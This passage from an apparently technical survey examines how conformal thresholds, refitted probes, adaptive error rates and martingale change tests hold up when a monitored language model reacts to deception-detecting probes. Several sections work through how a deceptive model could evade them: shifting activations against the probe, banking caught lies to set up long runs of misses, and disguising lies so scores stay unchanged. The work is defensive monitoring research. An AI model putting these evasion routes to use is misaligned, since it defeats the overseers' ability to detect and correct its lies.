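One more unit of change along θ adds ‖θ‖ to the score, while its cost rises with the distance already covered. The two balance at

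x′ = x + θ/(2c)

A model that gains from a low probe score would move its activations in the direction opposite to *w*, from *a* to *a* − *w*/(2c). If *w* has length 1, every deceptive score falls by 1/(2c), which is half a point at c = 1 and two points at c = 0.25. When the developer refits the probe and *w* changes slightly, the activations move by 1/(2c) times the size of that change.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use this rate of movement as L, but L measures total variation, so the rate must first be converted. If the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a small shift produces a total variation distance of about 0.4 times the shift's length. L is then about 0.2/c. At c = 0.4, L is 0.5 and four times as much data is needed. Halving c to 0.2 raises L to 1, where the impossibility theorem starts to apply.

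The difference between the two distances also matters for convergence. Mahrous and Di Pietro use Perdomo and colleagues' convergence condition but replace the Wasserstein sensitivity K with L. Suppose a forecast θ is repeatedly refit to match an outcome that is normally distributed with mean 0.3 + 2θ and standard deviation 1. The stable forecast is −0.3. L is 0.8 and, for squared loss, β equals γ, so the condition Lβ/γ < 1 holds. Yet each refit doubles the forecast's distance from −0.3. K is 2, which correctly indicates that the loop diverges. A developer who relies on repeated refitting therefore needs to bound K for convergence and L for coverage.

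### The credit-scoring test

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their method on a public dataset of loan applicants, with simulated manipulation of varying strength. Their procedure repeatedly refits the predictor, averages the later versions, and then calibrates on fresh cases. They compared it with standard conformal prediction calibrated on data from before any manipulation.

As manipulation became stronger, the standard method's coverage fell well below its 90% target, while the new method's coverage stayed close to the target. The standard method's prediction ranges hardly changed in width, but the new method's became much wider at high levels of manipulation.

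The comparison changes two things, because the new method uses both a refitted predictor and fresh calibration data. The first step of the transfer proof implies that fresh calibration data alone should bring coverage back to 90% for any fixed predictor. A fairer baseline would have kept the original predictor and recalibrated it on manipulated data. Refitting might still have produced narrower ranges than that baseline.

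### Keeping errors low in every round

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, let the data depend on the threshold itself and try to keep the error rate within its target throughout the loop. They start from a threshold that can't produce errors. For a monitor that must not miss deception, this is an alarm that goes off for every response. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect labelled cases while the current threshold is in use.
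2. For each higher threshold, add up the miss rate it would have had on these cases, a margin for sampling error, and τ times its distance from the current threshold.
3. Move to the highest threshold for which this sum is at most α.
4. Stop once the moves become smaller than a preset step.

The term with τ allows for the model's reaction to the new threshold. If the target is 10% and τ = 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.5 takes five points off the target for this reaction, and the sampling margin takes off another two. The new threshold may therefore miss at most 3% of the deceptive cases in the sample.

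Li and colleagues define sensitivity as how far the distribution of losses moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the threshold. If τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, then with a chosen probability, such as 90%, the error rate stays at or below α in every round. The final error rate also comes within a chosen distance of α, so the procedure doesn't stop at a needlessly cautious threshold.

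They tested this on the same credit data, where simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk of default by 0.3 and did so whenever that would get them approved. The target allowed the bank to approve future defaulters without human review in at most 30% of cases. With 2,000 cases per round, the procedure met its guarantee whenever τ was at least the sensitivity, which was no more than 1.38 in this simulation. It also kept the final error rate within the target at some lower values of τ, including 0.5.

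Outside a simulation, the sensitivity is usually unknown. Li and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge to choose a large enough τ. A larger τ means smaller steps and more rounds, each of which needs new labels. If the sample is too small for the chosen τ and the desired precision, the procedure returns its starting point, which raises an alarm on everything.

Recalibration without such a safeguard can go badly wrong in its early rounds. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that predict one another's paths and keep a conformal safety margin around each prediction. When one vehicle widens its margin, it drives differently, and the others react. With three vehicles and a target of 10%, a single calibration on 1,000 recorded encounters left 40.4% of true positions outside the margins. Binny and Dixit then recalibrated repeatedly on new encounters, either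 keeping the path predictor fixed or retraining it as well. The shares outside the margins were:

| Round | Recalibration only | Recalibration and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Both versions met the stopping rule after four rounds. But the margins began to change again when Binny and Dixit kept running the version that had no retraining, so they concluded that its equilibrium was unstable. A loop may therefore not have settled even if its margins have stopped changing for a round or two.

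The reaction can also make a threshold too cautious. With two vehicles and a target of 15% of positions outside the margins, calibrating once left only 0.3% outside, and some vehicles blocked each other and never reached their goals.

### The loop with a language model

Some experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* carried out part of this loop by repeatedly refitting the probe during training. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3 14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. New probes trained afterwards detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99.

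Each refit used the same labelled texts, run through the updated model, so it could track changes in how the model processes those texts but not changes in what it writes. A conformal threshold would need labelled examples of the model's own new responses. The researchers reported AUROC, not coverage, so the result shows that refitting can keep a probe useful, but not that a 90% coverage guarantee still holds.

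Recalibrating a probe without refitting it can preserve the guarantee but leave the alarm useless. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that after a Mistral model was trained against probes for 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to score harmful answers below safe ones. Probes refitted at different layers reached 0.83–0.87. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, an alarm on the original probe that caught 90% of harmful answers would also flag about 98% of safe ones, compared with 38–47% for the refitted probes. Moving the old monitor to another layer would not have solved the problem, because the original probes had lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onward.

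Refitting may also make some other precautions unnecessary. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that keeping a separate group of probes out of training added little when the developer could retrain the probe.

Nobody has measured L for an activation probe. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating it from pilot deployments. A developer could train copies of a model against two slightly different probes and compare their responses. But L is the largest ratio over all pairs of probes, so one comparison gives only a lower bound on L, and the guarantee needs an upper bound.

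The value of L also depends on the units used to measure distance between probes. If a developer doubles every probe's weights and threshold, the alarm decisions stay the same, but the distances between probes double. For a model that reacts only to the alarms, L then halves. A value such as L = 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

Models may also react in ways no value of L can describe. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same predictor twice produces the same data both times. But a model that has learned to evade last month's probe keeps that ability in its weights, so returning to an older probe may not bring back the older responses. D would then have to depend on the whole history of probes. A small change to the probe could also cause a large change in the model's reaction, if training finds activations that evade one probe but not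 a slightly different one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that refitting can quickly become unstable when the data jump in this way.

Even if the loop converges, coverage at equilibrium doesn't protect users in earlier rounds. A developer can avoid exposing users to those rounds by running the loop before release and then recalibrating on new responses from the final model. The loop starts again if a later update changes the weights, or if the model adapts to the threshold through notes it keeps between conversations.

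## Online recalibration and tests for change

A developer who recalibrates only after updates will miss changes between them, such as a model adapting through its own notes. Online methods adjust the threshold as outcomes arrive, and they guarantee a long-run error rate without assuming exchangeability. Other methods keep the threshold fixed and test whether exchangeability has failed, so the developer knows when to recalibrate.

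### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working error rate αₜ, which sets the threshold for case t. Once the outcome is known, they move the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ)

Here errorₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. To control misses, a developer would apply the rule only to deceptive responses, so that an error is a deceptive response that raised no alarm. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and each catch raises it by 0.0005. Lowering the working rate tends to lower the alarm threshold.

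The average error rate then has to end up near α.

1. The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the alarm goes off for every response, so no miss can happen and the rate rises. Above 1, the alarm never goes off, so every deceptive response is a miss and the rate falls. A single step is shorter than γ, so the rate can't pass 0 or 1 by more than γ.
2. Let z be the working rate after T cases. It equals the starting rate plus all the steps, so z = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors).
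3. Rearranging gives (number of errors)/T − α = (α₁ − z)/(γT).
4. By the first step, the right-hand side can't be further from zero than

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof doesn't depend on how the cases arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the probe and the current threshold picks every case.

With α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 deceptive responses, the bound is 0.905/50, so the miss rate is within about 1.8 percentage points of 10%. Most of that margin is below 10%, where it is harmless. There can be between 819 and 1,021 misses, and the upper limit holds because the working rate can't end below −0.005.

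Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, predicting each day's volatility with γ = 0.005. Coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance alone, whereas a fixed error rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### What a long-run average allows

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream. In the example, the guarantee still allows about a thousand misses, and these could be the lies that matter most.

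A model could even set up a long run of misses by first telling lies that the alarm catches. Suppose it tells 1,800 blatant lies that all score above every calibration response. The alarm catches each one, and the working rate climbs from 0.1 to 1. If the model then switches to lies that score below every calibration response, about 220 in a row get past the alarm before it starts going off for every response. The miss rate over the whole period is about 11%, which the bound allows. Without the blatant lies, just over 20 in a row would have gotten past.

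A monitor can also meet the target without using the probe, by flagging everything for nine deceptive responses and nothing for the tenth. The update rule comes close to this when γ is large. With γ = 1, one miss at a working rate of 0.1 sends the rate to −0.8, and the monitor then flags every response until nine more deceptive ones have passed, which takes about 900 conversations if 1% contain deception. Raising γ from 0.005 to 1 also shrinks the bound for 10,000 cases from 1.8 percentage points to 0.02, so choosing γ by the bound alone would give the less useful monitor. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large γ makes the prediction sets swing between extremes, and they chose 0.005 because it kept the rate fairly stable.

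The rule also needs the true label after every decision. In the stock example, the market supplies it the next day. Schirmer and colleagues describe the lack of safety labels during use as an inherent difficulty of monitoring language models. If 1% of responses are deceptive, finding 10,000 of them means reviewing a million conversations, and the model may be able to fool the reviewer.

Reviewing only the flagged conversations would be worse than not updating at all. It would find only lies the alarm caught, so the recorded error would always be 0 and the working rate would rise with each one, until the alarm stopped going off after 1,800 caught lies.

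### Weighting errors by harm

A developer can give serious misses more weight. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extend the update rule to any loss between 0 and 1. Applied to an alarm threshold λ, it becomes

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − lossₜ)

where ε is the acceptable average loss and η the step size. A missed lie about a film recommendation might count as 0.01 and one about sabotaged code as 1. Honest responses and caught lies count as 0. Much the same telescoping argument gives, after t conversations,

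average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

This requires a safe threshold λ_safe. If λ stays at or below it for K cases in a row, the average loss over those cases must be at most ε, whatever the cases are. A prediction set always has such a threshold, because it can include every label. For an alarm, the developer has to make it go off on every case when λ is below some value, and the alarm has to stop the response before the response does harm.

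Suppose ε = 0.001, η = 1, K = 1 and the starting threshold is three points above the safe one. Over 10,000 conversations, the total loss is at most 10 + 4 = 14, which could come from 14 of the worst lies or 1,400 trivial ones. After each of the worst lies, the threshold drops by about a point and takes about 1,000 harmless conversations to recover, during which there are extra false alarms. A smaller step size η would disturb the threshold less but react more slowly. In a simulation of a robot crossing a square full of pedestrians, Lekeufack and colleagues found that step sizes near zero led to collisions.

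Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this theory to decide how much weight an AI agent's choices should give to the concerns of weaker overseers. Here a higher λ means more caution, and from some level λ* on, the agent always takes a default action assumed to be harmless. After n actions,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting level. If feedback arrives up to D actions late, the 1 becomes D + 1. A review backlog of 5,000 actions could therefore add 5,000 to the total permitted loss, or 50 percentage points to the average over 10,000 actions. Random errors in the observed loss add a term that shrinks as 1/√n, provided they average out to zero, which errors caused by a model that hides its lies would not do. Overman and Bayati note that a method for controlling long-run rates is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes,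 since a single one barely changes the average.

### Betting against exchangeability

Tests for change use the same rank argument as conformal prediction. For each new case, the conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far that are below the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests exchangeability with a betting game. A tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by f(p), where p is the case's conformal p-value and f is a nonnegative function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Under exchangeability, the expected capital after each case equals the capital before it, so the capital is a martingale. A tester who stops on first reaching a capital of c therefore still has an expected capital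 of at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching c is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set at a capital of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

For example, f(p) = 1.5 − p increases the capital when new scores are unusually low. If lies start to score lower than 90% of earlier lies, p is about 0.1 and the capital grows by 40% with each lie, so it passes 100 after 14 lies.

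How quickly the test detects a change depends heavily on the choice of score. Vovk and colleagues trained predictors of wine quality on white wines, ran the test on more white wines, and then switched to red. Depending on the score, the median number of red wines before the alarm ranged from 29 to 720. The score that triggered the alarm fastest measured how far a wine's chemistry was from that of the training wines and did not use quality.

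The capital also shrinks while nothing changes. A tester who always bets with 1.5 − p typically loses about 4% per case, and has about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ left after 1,000 cases without a change. If every later p-value is 0.1, reaching a capital of 100 then takes 148 cases instead of 14. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that with the standard method, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They divide the starting capital among many bets, one starting at each point in time, so that some of it remains when the change comes. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that for late changes essentially no test can do better.

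A change can also be hard to detect because it comes too early. Fifty old cases followed by a million new ones look almost the same as a stream that was always like the new cases. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider a change that comes after a fixed number of cases, where the new cases could also have occurred before it. They prove that no test that bounds the false alarm probability for every distribution is certain to detect such a change, however long it runs. Vovk and colleagues saw something similar after their data changed to red wine, when some of their martingales stopped growing because red wine had become normal. A developer should therefore start the test with a large set of calibration cases.

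### Why rare changes take so long to detect

The speed of detection depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this purpose is the average logarithm of how much more probable a new case is after the change than before it. The best possible bet adds this amount per case to the logarithm of the capital, so reaching 100 takes about

log(100) / divergence

cases. If only a small share ρ of cases changes, the divergence is roughly proportional to ρ². Evidence comes from fewer cases, and each is weaker evidence because most unusual scores still come from unchanged cases. Halving the share therefore makes detection take about four times as long. The exception is a change that produces scores practically never seen before, but a model hiding its lies would produce ordinary ones.

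Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution and the changed scores are one standard deviation lower. If every case changes, the best betting strategy needs about 9 cases to detect the change. If 10% change, it needs about 630, and if 1% change, about 55,000. These figures assume the tester knows both distributions and starts at the moment of the change, so real tests take longer.

Without labels, a test has to use the scores of all conversations. In the earlier example, honest responses score around 0 and lies around 4. If 1% of conversations contain a lie and the model starts disguising a tenth of its lies so that they score like honest responses, the best test needs about 117,000 conversations to detect the change, and the model would hide about 117 lies in them. Even then, the test would show only that high scores had become rarer, which would also happen if the model had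 started to lie less.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured detection times for four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sets, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions passed a threshold. Each combination of classifier, altered set and window size was run with 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

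In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With the shorter window, the alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts. Every altered stream eventually set it off, so the remaining runs failed only because of false alarms. But the test was easy, because almost every prompt changed at once and most went from harmless to harmful. It also measured only whether the scores had changed, not whether the classifier had become less accurate.

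Leong also simulated streams in which only some prompts changed. The same monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of prompts had changed. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of prompts, but it took about 930 prompts to do so, compared with 88 when 12% had changed. Cutting the share of changed prompts to a third made detection take about 10.6 times as long, close to the factor of nine that the square rule predicts.

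A more sensitive test also raises more false alarms when harmless traffic is varied. On a mixture of harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the window monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

### Changes that the scores don't show

If a model replaces honest answers with lies that score exactly like them, the distribution of scores stays the same. The distribution of p-values doesn't change either, so the chance of an alarm at a capital of 100 stays at or below 1%, no matter how many lies follow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove more generally that turning cases into scores can never increase the divergence between the old and new distributions. If the score distribution is unchanged, that divergence is zero after scoring, and collecting more scores doesn't help detect the change.

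Leong's experiments include a similar case. An attack had found suffixes that made one classifier score harmful prompts at around 0.01, which counts as safe. When Leong streamed 22 of these prompts through that classifier, the monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. This happened even though the software had truncated long texts and cut the suffixes off four of the prompts, leaving those four undisguised.

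A second classifier's score can help detect prompts that the first classifier misses. In a larger set of 49 prompts that got past the same classifier, 37 had scores that disagreed strongly with those from Llama Guard, another safety classifier. Leong also let an attacker optimise against two closely related classifiers at once. Of 13 prompts that both had initially flagged, the attacker got six past both. A developer could compare two probes in the same way, but the monitored model might learn to lower both scores.

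True labels can reveal changes that do not appear in any score. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) runs two martingales in parallel. One tests for changes in the size of prediction errors, which requires the true label after each case, and the other tests for changes in the inputs alone. If only the inputs change, the method adapts by reweighting the calibration cases. If both martingales detect a change, the shift is too large for reweighting to handle. If only the errors change, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed, as it would if the same activations had started to accompany lies.

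Prinster and colleagues compared their method with directly tracking how often the prediction sets missed the true value, limiting the false alarm probability to 1% for both. On data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, while direct tracking took 537, 603 and 803.

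A later correction revised the theorem behind the method, because the p-values are not always independent. The corrected version assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. This assumption holds in the reported experiments, but might not hold for a model that starts to evade the monitor after several alarms in a row.

An alarm doesn't restore the guarantee. Leong tried reweighting the calibration cases after each alarm, without new labels. For three of the four classifiers, the program that estimates the weights could separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so every calibration case got the same minimum weight and reweighting had almost no effect. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration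 prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels had changed along with the inputs, and reweighting has no theoretical guarantee in that case.
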